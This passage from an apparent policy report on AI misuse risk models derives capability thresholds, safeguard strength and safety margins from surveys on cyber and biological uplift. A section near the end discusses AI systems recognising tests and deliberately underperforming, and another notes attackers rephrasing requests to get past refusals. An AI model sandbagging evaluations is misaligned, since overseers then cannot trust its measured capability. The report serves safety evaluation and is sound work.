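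SaferAI included small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move to larger ones. It found little sign of this for ransomware, where the numbers of attackers and successful attacks grow mainly for small companies. For infrastructure, an AI system that solved every task would draw more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks would still increase more at small ones.

In almost every risk model, the estimates become more spread out as AI capability increases. In the model that human experts assessed, very high damage also becomes more plausible as AI improves. All four factors contribute similar uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would narrow the result only a little. SaferAI calls the results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, and the October 2025 figures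 are of little use for estimating the risk from the stronger systems released since then.

### Costs and total damage

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how AI affects the cost of carrying out cyberattacks. According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose typical attacks, then divided each attack into stages. Experts identified the costly bottleneck steps, and the researchers measured how much cheaper AI makes them.

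Cost savings show where AI helps most, but estimating harm from them requires an assumption about what limits the number of attacks. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 for one step, and AI halves the cost of that step. The attack now costs $70,000, so a group with a fixed budget could attack 43% more often. If the group is short of suitable victims rather than money, it may keep the savings instead.

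Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimated the baseline damage from cybercrime worldwide, then asked how much uplift from AI would add $1 billion or $10 billion. This is close to working back from a risk threshold, and it shows how strict an absolute limit can be. SaferAI cites an estimate of existing damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the baseline were $300 billion, an increase of a third of one percent would add $1 billion. Nobody could detect that increase in the yearly figures, because ransoms and other costs fluctuate far more.

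Other attacks have almost no history to compare with. In a July 2026 report on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to count as catastrophic. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### Computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers worms that destroy or lock up data. It estimates that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. With modest changes, either might have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

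Both attacks relied on powerful hacking tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Attackers used the tools within two months of the leak, which suggests the lack of such tools had been holding them back. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat the ability to develop tools like these as the main bottleneck. They ask how the risk would change if a study found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop such a tool within three months of full-time work. They assume that anyone can download the AI system and that it has no safeguards.

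They put this question to cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, and each round had between 17 and 21 participants. The table gives the median answers for 2026. The baseline figures in the first row are calculated from the reported increases.

| | Experts, baseline | Experts, with the AI capability | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with the AI capability |
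|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the baseline figures in the second row. Attacks since 2009 imply expected damage of only about $1 billion a year. The respondents' own answers about the chance of a large attack also imply much lower figures, about $2.4 billion for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters.

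The extreme end of the estimates probably explains this. The median expert put a 0.095% probability on damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That possibility alone adds about $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage, at least as much as the historical record implies for all worms.

Their risk model multiplies estimates of attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage, which gives a marginal risk from the first major worm of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Experts, superforecasters and the two researchers broadly agreed on the total but disagreed about who would be responsible, especially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable medium-skilled hackers are. Giving more hackers the ability to attack adds less risk if states are the main danger than if hackers are.

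The median superforecaster expected the capability in 2029, and the median expert expected it in 2031. Those dates now look late, because in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better than earlier systems at turning software flaws into working attacks. Halstead and Righetti don't think anyone has met their condition, since Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards when they wrote. This limit on access is a reason to think the risk is lower for now, but Mythos may still have the capability. They did not investigate this in depth, and find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable system at the level of Mythos would meet the condition.

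### What experts expect for epidemics

The broadest estimates for biological risks come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

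The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that developers keep their most advanced systems closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their refusals, and that major economies require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the marginal risk. But an AI developer can provide only some of them itself, so it can't claim the whole reduction when it sets a capability threshold.

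Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' answers therefore imply a yearly risk of 1.5%.

A later survey casts doubt on that reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the institute's survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage.

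The two groups had different members, and some in the later group may not have known about the test result. Still, the difference suggests that a forecast about a hypothetical score may not hold once an AI system achieves it. When people imagine an AI system that beats expert virologists, they may picture one that is also far more useful in a laboratory, but a real system can reach that score without the other abilities that made the score seem alarming.

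### Lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a risk model to estimate the part of bioterrorism risk that comes from an individual or very small group deliberately starting an epidemic. He defined the AI capability by two hypothetical trial results, in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11% and helps them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists considers satisfactory.

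The table uses his central values to show where the risk comes from. The rows for attacks per year follow by multiplication.

| | Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience | Other science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, without AI → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
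| Would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year, without AI | 0.006 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Expected attacks per year, with AI | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

Righetti labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. But his totals for the number of capable people fit much better if the row shows the share who would get through, and elsewhere he calls it the operational success rate.

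Without AI, trained biologists account for about three quarters of the expected attacks. With AI, other science and engineering graduates account for about 60%, because there are so many of them. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would start an epidemic, so AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty, gives 0.15% and about 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

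Almost half of this increase comes from Righetti's assumption that people outside the first group would be twice as willing to attack if they knew that AI made success more likely. If their willingness didn't change, the same calculation would give a yearly chance of about 0.7%. The assumption is plausible, but a laboratory trial can't test it, and Righetti lists willingness to attack among the areas with the weakest evidence.

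The expected number of deaths depends just as much on how severe an epidemic is. Righetti based severity on natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He also considered AI that could help identify more dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only a little further, to 1.3%, but raises expected deaths to about 50,000 because he assumes that each epidemic would be four times as deadly.

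His 90% ranges are very wide. With AI, the chance of an epidemic could be from 0.15% to 13% a year, and expected deaths from about 1,200 to 305,000. The lower end of the range with AI equals his central estimate without it.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. That is close to Righetti's result, but they had read a draft with his reasoning and may have anchored on it. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap. In an accompanying survey, people split into two camps over whether any known virus would be suitable for such an attack. Righetti published few details about that step because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't fully check it.

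### The laboratory trial

The estimates for biology all depend on whether AI helps people do practical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit research group, tested this in a randomised controlled trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks that are also needed to reconstruct a virus. Active Site gave them the materials but few instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI systems from the summer of 2025, some without their biological safeguards.

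AI did not help the novices complete all three core tasks. According to Parry and colleagues, 5.2% of the group with AI did so, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that means four people with AI and five without it.

With so few successes, the trial can't show that AI had no effect. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% range for the true effect of about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The top of that range is below the 10-point improvement in Righetti's scenario, though his scenario concerns graduates who have three months to complete a harder task. But the trial can't exclude a doubling of the success rate from about 7% to nearly 14%, and in a risk model a doubling at this step could double the number of capable attackers.

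Before they knew the results, respondents in the institute's later survey predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Specialists had underestimated AI in the earlier survey, expecting it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but in the later one they greatly overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. A capability threshold that relies on test scores could therefore be reached much sooner than experts predict, when the system adds less risk than they assume.

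The trial changed people's overall estimates only slightly. Of the 65 respondents who took part again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the forecasts were for 2028 and the trial used AI systems from the summer of 2025.

Respondents also estimated the outbreak risk given possible results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer systems. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. It was 1.3% if 50% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, almost the same as the 1.25% in the institute's earlier survey for AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. Respondents expected lower success rates, with a median prediction for the group with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but these predictions could be as wrong as earlier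 ones about test scores.

### How far the estimates agree

The median estimates agree quite well on the relative increase in likelihood.

| Estimate | Harm | AI capability | Yearly chance without → with the capability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Matches top virologists on a written test | 0.3% → 1.5% | 5 times |
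| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | 11% of graduates can make a virus, up from 1% | 0.15% → 1.0% | 7 times |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | Same | 0.1% → 0.6% | 6 times |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 25% of novices complete laboratory tasks, compared with 5% without AI | 0.3% → 0.7% | About 2 times |
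| Halstead and Righetti, experts | Worm attack, at least $10 billion in damage | 25% of moderately skilled hackers can make powerful tools | 12% → 41% | 3.5 times |
| Halstead and Righetti, superforecasters | Same | Same | 5% → 15% | 3 times |

All these increases are between about twofold and sevenfold, and the median baselines for epidemics are within a factor of three of one another. Individual estimates differ far more. In the first round of the later epidemic survey, the middle half of the baseline estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Righetti's ranges for expected deaths with and without AI each span more than a factor of 100. For ransomware, the human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than a factor of 10.

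The agreement between the medians is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies are not independent. Righetti worked on both GovAI models. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both epidemic surveys, recommended the superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's work, and helped run the survey on worms. Righetti also used results from the institute's first epidemic survey to check some of his own.

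People may also tend to raise a small probability severalfold when they hear about any worrying capability. The first epidemic survey gives some reason to suspect this. The experts' estimates were 1.5% for success on a written test and 1.25% for the ability to help half of all non-experts make a virus, a very different achievement that, if anything, should have worried them more. In the later survey, respondents considered several results of the same trial, and their estimates rose steadily with the success rate. Comparing levels of one capability seems to produce more useful answers than asking about unrelated capabilities one at a time.

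## Finding the capability level that should trigger safeguards

Once analysts have estimated how harm grows with capability, they can set the capability threshold at the lowest level where the estimated marginal risk would exceed the risk threshold without new safeguards.

The estimate has to leave out new safeguards because the threshold is supposed to show when they become necessary. If a developer counted the safeguards it planned to add, even a very dangerous system could appear below the threshold, and nothing would trigger the safeguards.

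The rule uses the lowest such level because estimated risk doesn't always rise with capability. SaferAI's simulated experts, for example, sometimes gave lower estimates for a more capable system. The estimated risk could therefore exceed the limit at one level, fall below it at the next and exceed it again later. A more capable system can usually do whatever a weaker one can, so the dip is more likely to be an error than a real drop in risk, and safeguards should start at the first level where the estimate exceeds the limit.

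Koessler and colleagues think this calculation should inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it, because risk estimates are still unreliable. A developer might choose a lower level than the calculation gives if, for instance, its risk model leaves out an important scenario.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator allows an AI system to add at most 100 expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Attackers make two attempts a year, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. An attempt succeeds only if all four of its steps succeed.

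| | No AI | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Obtaining materials | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Production | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Release | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3% | 0.45% | 1.2% |
| Expected deaths per year | 60 | 90 | 240 |
| Extra deaths per year | | 30 | 180 |

For level B, the calculation is:

2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 240 expected deaths a year

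A system at level A adds 30 deaths a year, which is within the limit. A system at level B adds 180, so the capability threshold falls at B.

The risk crosses the limit somewhere between A and B. If it rises in a straight line, the extra deaths reach 100 a little less than halfway from A to B. A developer that waits until a system reaches B before applying safeguards could release a system just below B that adds almost 180 deaths a year. Analysts should estimate the risk at more capability levels near the limit, or treat any system clearly above A as having reached the threshold.

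The threshold also moves when the estimates change. If the extra risk were four times as high, it would be 120 deaths at A and 720 at B, and the threshold would be at A. The threshold would also be at A if AI help encouraged more people to try and the number of attempts at that level doubled from two to four. Attacks would then kill 180 people a year, 120 more than without AI.

Better defences raise the threshold. If they halved the chance of a successful release, from 30% to 15%, every figure for deaths would halve too. A system at B would then add 90 deaths a year, and the threshold would lie above B for as long as the defences held.

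### How sure to be

An estimate of 180 extra deaths could be much too high or too low, so a regulator must decide how much doubt to tolerate. Suppose 30 and 180 are medians, and the analysts see a 10% chance that the extra risk is more than four times the median and a 10% chance that it is less than a quarter of it. If they use a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities produced by multiplying uncertain factors, the mean is about 1.8 times the median.

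| Safeguards become necessary when | Extra deaths at A | Extra deaths at B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts are 90% sure that the risk exceeds the limit (10th percentile) | 7.5 | 45 | Above B |
| The median exceeds the limit | 30 | 180 | B |
| The mean exceeds the limit | 54 | 323 | B |
| Analysts are no longer 90% sure that the risk is within the limit (90th percentile) | 120 | 720 | A |

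The same estimates can put the threshold at A, at B or above B, depending on the rule. Murray and colleagues want their models to support statements of 90% confidence that damage exceeds a certain amount. These statements correspond to the most permissive rule in the table. A developer that used such a statement as its trigger could release a dangerous system because the evidence of danger wasn't strong enough. A regulator who wants 90% confidence in safety needs the strictest rule.

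A limit on expected deaths is naturally a limit on the mean. The mean also reflects how bad the worst outcomes are, whereas a percentile ignores everything beyond it. For example, if a system has a 5% chance of adding 4,000 deaths a year and otherwise adds none, the mean is 200, twice the limit, but the 90th percentile is zero. The drawback of the mean is its sensitivity to such extremes.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds for all leading AI companies. For biological attacks, it would require safeguards when, at the 90th percentile of the simulated estimates, attackers' chances of success rose by more than a preset factor, such as two. This is a cautious choice, but it would still miss the 5% chance of 4,000 deaths. It seems safer to require safeguards when either the mean or the 90th percentile exceeds the limit, since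 the mean accounts for rare disasters and the 90th percentile accounts for wide uncertainty. In the worked example, this puts the threshold at A.

### How strong the safeguards must be

The same estimates show how effective the safeguards must be. Suppose that attackers whom the safeguards stop from using the AI system carry on without it, with their baseline chance of success. Stopping half of the assisted attempts then removes half of the extra risk, and the share that the safeguards must stop is:

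Share to stop = 1 − (limit ÷ extra risk without safeguards)

At level B, safeguards must stop about 45% of assisted attempts under the central estimate of 180 extra deaths (1 − 100/180), and about 87% under the pessimistic estimate of 720. At level A, they must stop only about 17%, even under the pessimistic estimate. Setting the threshold cautiously at A may therefore add little burden, because fairly weak safeguards are enough there.

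The share of attempts the developer has to stop at level B depends on what blocked attackers do next. If they gave up, stopping a third would be enough on the central estimate. If they all switched to a competitor's system at level A, the developer would have to stop 54%.

Stopping a persistent attacker is also much harder than refusing a single request. Suppose a system refuses 87% of dangerous requests and an attacker can try ten phrasings of the same request. If the tries are independent, the system will refuse all ten only 25% of the time. To stop 87% of such attackers, it would have to refuse 98.6% of requests. Developers should therefore measure how often persistent attackers fail, because that rate may be much lower than the refusal rate.

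The more risk a system would add without safeguards, the larger the share of assisted attempts its safeguards must stop. Stopping 90% is enough for a system that would add up to ten times the limit, and stopping 99% is enough for up to a hundred times. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimate that a system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in damage a year if anyone could use it online. To keep the increase below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public service.

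This figure is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, but their source gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted level of access is about 7% at the low end of that range and 0.7% at the high end. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. Nearly three quarters of the extra damage comes from less skilled attackers who use phishing and common malicious software, and Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced against these attacks. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that damage, about $18 billion would remain, and the developer would still have to cut access to about 5.5%.

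The conclusion that unrestricted public access would exceed the limit is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages, but it still depends on the team's own guesses about how much AI increases attacks. The $1 billion limit is also much stricter here than in the laws it comes from, because they apply it to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a whole year of mostly small crimes.

Anterola and colleagues treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and don't claim that any existing safeguards meet it. Auditors would need to know how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and refusals, and how often thieves take over accounts or steal the model. Public data may not exist for some of these rates.

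The acceptable level of capability also depends on how the model is released. The developer of an open-weight model can't count on stopping any attempts at misuse, so the capability threshold becomes a limit on which models it may release openly. A model above that limit might still be acceptable if the developer kept it on its own servers and gave access only to customers it had vetted.

### Thresholds for combinations of capabilities

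Level B combines an improvement in obtaining materials with one in production. The table shows the extra deaths per year for other combinations, with everything else the same as in the worked example.

| Chance of obtaining materials | Production 10% | Production 15% | Production 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 30% | 30 | 75 | **120** |
| 40% | 60 | **120** | **180** |

Doubling either chance alone adds 60 deaths a year, which is within the limit, but doubling both adds 180. The capability threshold is therefore a boundary through the table, which the system in this example crosses when the product of the two chances exceeds about 5.3%.

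A developer can still use a separate threshold for each capability if it assumes that the other capability is as strong as it could plausibly be. If production could reach 20%, the threshold for obtaining materials would be about 27%. This is simple and safe, but it would require safeguards even for a system that helps a great deal with materials and not at all with production.

SaferAI has published estimates that could support a threshold on combinations of benchmark scores. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* plots the total risk from ransomware as a surface over the hardest tasks an AI system can solve in Cybench and BountyBench. The threshold is the line where this surface reaches the risk limit. The surface based on human experts' estimates would give a clear line because it rises steadily with both scores, but the one based on simulated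 experts' estimates is too jagged to do so.

### Turning the level into a test

Levels A and B describe what attackers can achieve. A developer can't measure that directly, so it needs tasks whose results indicate the level. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) suggests choosing the tasks by their effect on risk. For example, experts would pick the hacking task that an AI system would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Tasks chosen this way would have a clear real-world meaning, which ordinary benchmarks lack.

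Suppose a developer prepares 100 tasks for the worked example. Experts judge that a system at level A would solve 30 of them and one at level B would solve 60. If the risk rises in a straight line between these points, each additional task solved corresponds to five more deaths a year, and a system that solves 44 tasks reaches the limit of 100 deaths a year.

The tasks should cover the steps where AI changes the risk, which in the example are obtaining materials and production. If half of the tasks were about planning, a system could score much higher without adding any risk, or add risk with little effect on its score. For the same reason, Anterola and colleagues want their threshold for biological attacks to depend on uplift at the bottleneck steps, which they take to be mostly physical or to require practical skill. AI systems already do so well on written questions about planning that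 improvement there is weak evidence of a change in the overall chance of success.

As a working test for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring safeguards as soon as an AI system can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. Folkerts and colleagues had used this simulation to evaluate AI systems.

| AI system | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
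|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Nobody has to defend a particular percentage under this rule, and outsiders can repeat the test. But Anterola and colleagues justify the threshold by the change from no complete attacks to some, and say it would stand even if their damage estimates changed. They therefore do not derive it from a risk limit, and their own figures suggest it may be too high. If the extra damage were proportional to the share of complete attacks, $1 billion would correspond to a success rate below 1%. Also, most of the damage they estimate comes from phishing and other simple crimes, which a system could make worse without being able to complete the simulated attack.

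The test is also designed to guard against the wrong chance error. To prevent a fluke from triggering safeguards, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they use, a single success always meets this requirement, so it adds nothing. The greater danger is that a capable system fails by chance. A system that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 5% of tests. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 as having a success rate below 5%, but ten failures aren't enough to establish that. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident of it.

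A better rule would require safeguards unless the developer had run enough trials to show that the upper end of the interval for the success rate was below the threshold. This would also encourage developers to test more, which a rule triggered by any success discourages.

### Leaving a safety margin

A developer should add safeguards before the measured score reaches the threshold, because the score may understate what attackers could do with the system. Attackers might use better instructions or tools, or spend more on computing. In the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a system that fails at one budget may succeed at a larger one.

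Campos and colleagues therefore want tests to produce an upper estimate of capability. Testers should put at least as much effort into getting results from the system as attackers would, and give it extra computing power. Developers should repeat the tests whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount. They should also test at fixed intervals, since better tools and instructions can make a system more capable after training.

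The margin must also cover progress until the next test and the time needed to put safeguards in place. In the worked example, the limit corresponds to 44 tasks. Suppose attackers could get the system to solve eight more tasks than the testers did, and it might improve by six before the next test. The trigger should then be:

44 − 8 − 6 = 30 tasks

This is the score for level A. The calculation uses the central risk estimate, so the margin covers only errors in measuring capability. Under the pessimistic estimate, a system at level A already exceeds the limit, and the same margin would put the trigger at 16 tasks.

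A margin works only if the score rises gradually enough to give a warning. The share of complete attacks on the simulated network rose too abruptly, from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 60% for Mythos Preview in April. The average number of steps rose more steadily, from 11 to 16 to 22, so a trigger at 16 steps would have given about two months' notice. Counting partial progress is the better basis for a margin when the main test is all or nothing, although 16 is easy to choose in hindsight.

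With any margin, some systems will get safeguards before they need them. A developer can make the margin smaller by testing more often, which reduces the allowance for progress between tests, or by improving its tests, which reduces the allowance for what the testers missed.

### Saturated tests

Cybench was saturated by July 2026, with a top score of about 93%, up from 55% nine months earlier.

A saturated benchmark can still show that a system has passed a lower threshold. If the threshold was 60% on Cybench, a system that scores 93% has passed it, and the developer must have the corresponding safeguards in place. But the test can't show how far past the threshold the system is. The developer should treat a nearly perfect score as a minimum level of capability, and assume that the system has reached the next threshold until a harder test shows otherwise.

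A test can also look saturated in one version and difficult in another. On CyberGym, which uses real software flaws, the best systems succeeded at about 20% of the full set of 1,507 tasks. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own testing set-up. A 50% threshold would mean quite different things in the two versions, so it has to specify the tasks, tools and computing budget.

The gap is larger in biology. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that was unsaturated, accepted by several companies and covered every stage of an attack. The best systems scored about 52% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for experts, but that test covers only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues also lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps at the bottleneck steps, so they specified what a threshold for biological attacks should look like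 but did not claim that anyone could apply it yet.

### Systems that recognise tests

An AI system may notice that someone is testing it and perform worse than it could. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility for Anthropic's trials of how much its systems help experts with biological work. Anthropic had set a doubling of participants' scores as a warning sign. Scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful, with more critical errors.

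The newer system may have been worse at this kind of work. The difference could also be due to chance, because the trials were too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Or the system may have recognised the trial and deliberately underperformed. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and each implies something different about whether the system was near the threshold.

An ordinary safety margin can cover a system that solves eight more tasks for a skilled attacker than for a tester, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a system that fails on purpose could score zero. Developers can look for signs of deliberate failure by making tests resemble normal use, and by checking whether the score changes when they add or remove clues that the system is in a test. They can also decide that a new system scoring lower than its predecessor is not enough reason to relax safeguards.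 This precaution takes little effort and would have been reasonable for Claude Opus 4.6 whichever explanation was true.

Campos and colleagues expect capability tests to become insufficient eventually. Once a system has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs positive evidence that it won't cause harm, for example from studying its internal workings. They noted in early 2025 that no one had shown a method for providing strong assurance of this kind for large language models.

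### Pairing risk indicators with safeguard indicators

A capability threshold determines when a developer should add safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether they work. Campos and colleagues therefore pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding value. In their fictional example, a system that scores 60% on Cybench requires "security level 3", a standard of protection against theft, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

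Any two of the risk limit, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards determine the third, as the worked example shows. The table is based on the pessimistic estimates and on the assumption that risk rises linearly between levels A and B.

| Risk indicator: tasks solved | Extra deaths per year without safeguards | Control indicator: share of assisted attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
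| 30 (level A) | 120 | At least 17% |
| 45 | 420 | At least 77% |
| 60 (level B) | 720 | At least 87% |

If the developer allows a margin of 14 tasks, a system that solves 31 in a test must meet the requirement for 45.

The table also works from right to left. Suppose the best available safeguards stop 80% of assisted attempts. The risk then stays within the limit if the system would add no more than 500 deaths a year without safeguards, which corresponds to 49 tasks, or a measured score of 35 after the margin. Campos and colleagues think this direction is more realistic, because developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can't easily strengthen them. If a system needs more protection than its developer can provide, they want development to stop until the safeguards are good enough.

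The control indicator can differ by kind of safeguard. For protection against theft, the indicator could be a security level that outside auditors confirm. For protection against misuse, it could be the number of conversations per month in which users get past the system's refusals. This number is easy to track, but it counts only the cases that the developer detects, so it could fall because monitoring got worse.

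Companies have a similar two-stage arrangement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Once a system has reached a capability threshold and has additional safeguards, the company decides whether the remaining risk, or residual risk, is low enough for release. The forum's examples of the second stage use phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "adequately mitigated", which leave much more room for judgment than a number would.

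Some developers already have figures that they could turn into control indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a framework that scores each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards. The developer could set a maximum for the post-safeguard score in each area of risk, but hadn't done so. The developer also promised "rigorous security protocols" for more capable models, without specifying what level of security each capability threshold required.

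Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the main training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release the system. Developers can use smaller models to predict which thresholds the new system will probably reach, and start on the safeguards that take a long time to build. During training and after release, they should keep measuring both indicators, since a system can become more capable and attackers can find new ways around its safeguards.

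AI developers should also track indicators outside the company, such as how often criminals use AI, because more attempts at misuse can move the threshold even if the system's test scores stay the same.

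## How the risk estimates go wrong and how to tell

If a risk estimate is wrong, the capability threshold derived from it is too high or too low. How far off it is depends on the size of the error and on how quickly risk rises with capability.

### Small errors multiply

Suppose a modeller multiplies five factors, and each could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the risk estimate is off by a factor of 32 (2<sup>5</sup>). If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel out. Assume that each error follows a lognormal distribution and that a factor of two is one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The combined error then grows with the square root of the number of factors:

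2<sup>√5</sup> ≈ 4.7

The true risk has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 4.7 of the estimate and a 90% chance of being within a factor of 13.

This moves the threshold by the logarithm of the error divided by the logarithm of the factor by which risk rises per capability level. If risk rises tenfold per level, a 4.7-fold error moves the threshold by log 4.7 ÷ log 10, or 0.7 levels. The correlation in the table measures how closely the errors in any two factors move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

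| Correlation between errors | Error in the risk estimate | Shift if risk rises tenfold per level | Shift if risk doubles per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 levels | 2.2 levels |
| 0.2 | 8-fold | 0.9 levels | 3 levels |
| 0.5 | 15-fold | 1.2 levels | 3.9 levels |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1.5 levels | 5 levels |

The capability threshold is least certain where risk rises slowly with capability. If a developer's systems gain one level a year, an error of 0.7 levels means adding safeguards about eight months too early or too late. An error of 2.2 levels, where risk rises more slowly, means adding them more than two years too early or too late. When safeguards come too late, the risk reaches 4.7 times the limit in both cases, but it stays above the limit for much longer in the second.

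Learning the exact value of one of the five factors would reduce the independent error only from 4.7-fold to 4-fold.

A narrow range around the product of several rough guesses is a warning sign. The range may reflect only the precision of the simulation, since running it 100,000 times instead of 1,000 gives a steadier average without improving the inputs. An analyst can check this by recalculating the threshold with each factor at its lowest and highest plausible value, and then with all factors low or high together. If the threshold moves by two levels, the model can't support a choice between those levels.

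### Steps that depend on each other

In their list of open problems, Jackson and colleagues call the usual assumption of independent factors "rarely justified". Dependence widens the range of plausible results and, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers, can also raise the average. With more factors, the effect can be much larger. Suppose each of five factors is equally likely to be half its estimated value or one and a half times that value. If they vary independently, the average risk equals the product of the five estimates. If they are all low together or all high together, it is 3.8 times as large:

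(0.5<sup>5</sup> + 1.5<sup>5</sup>) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.8

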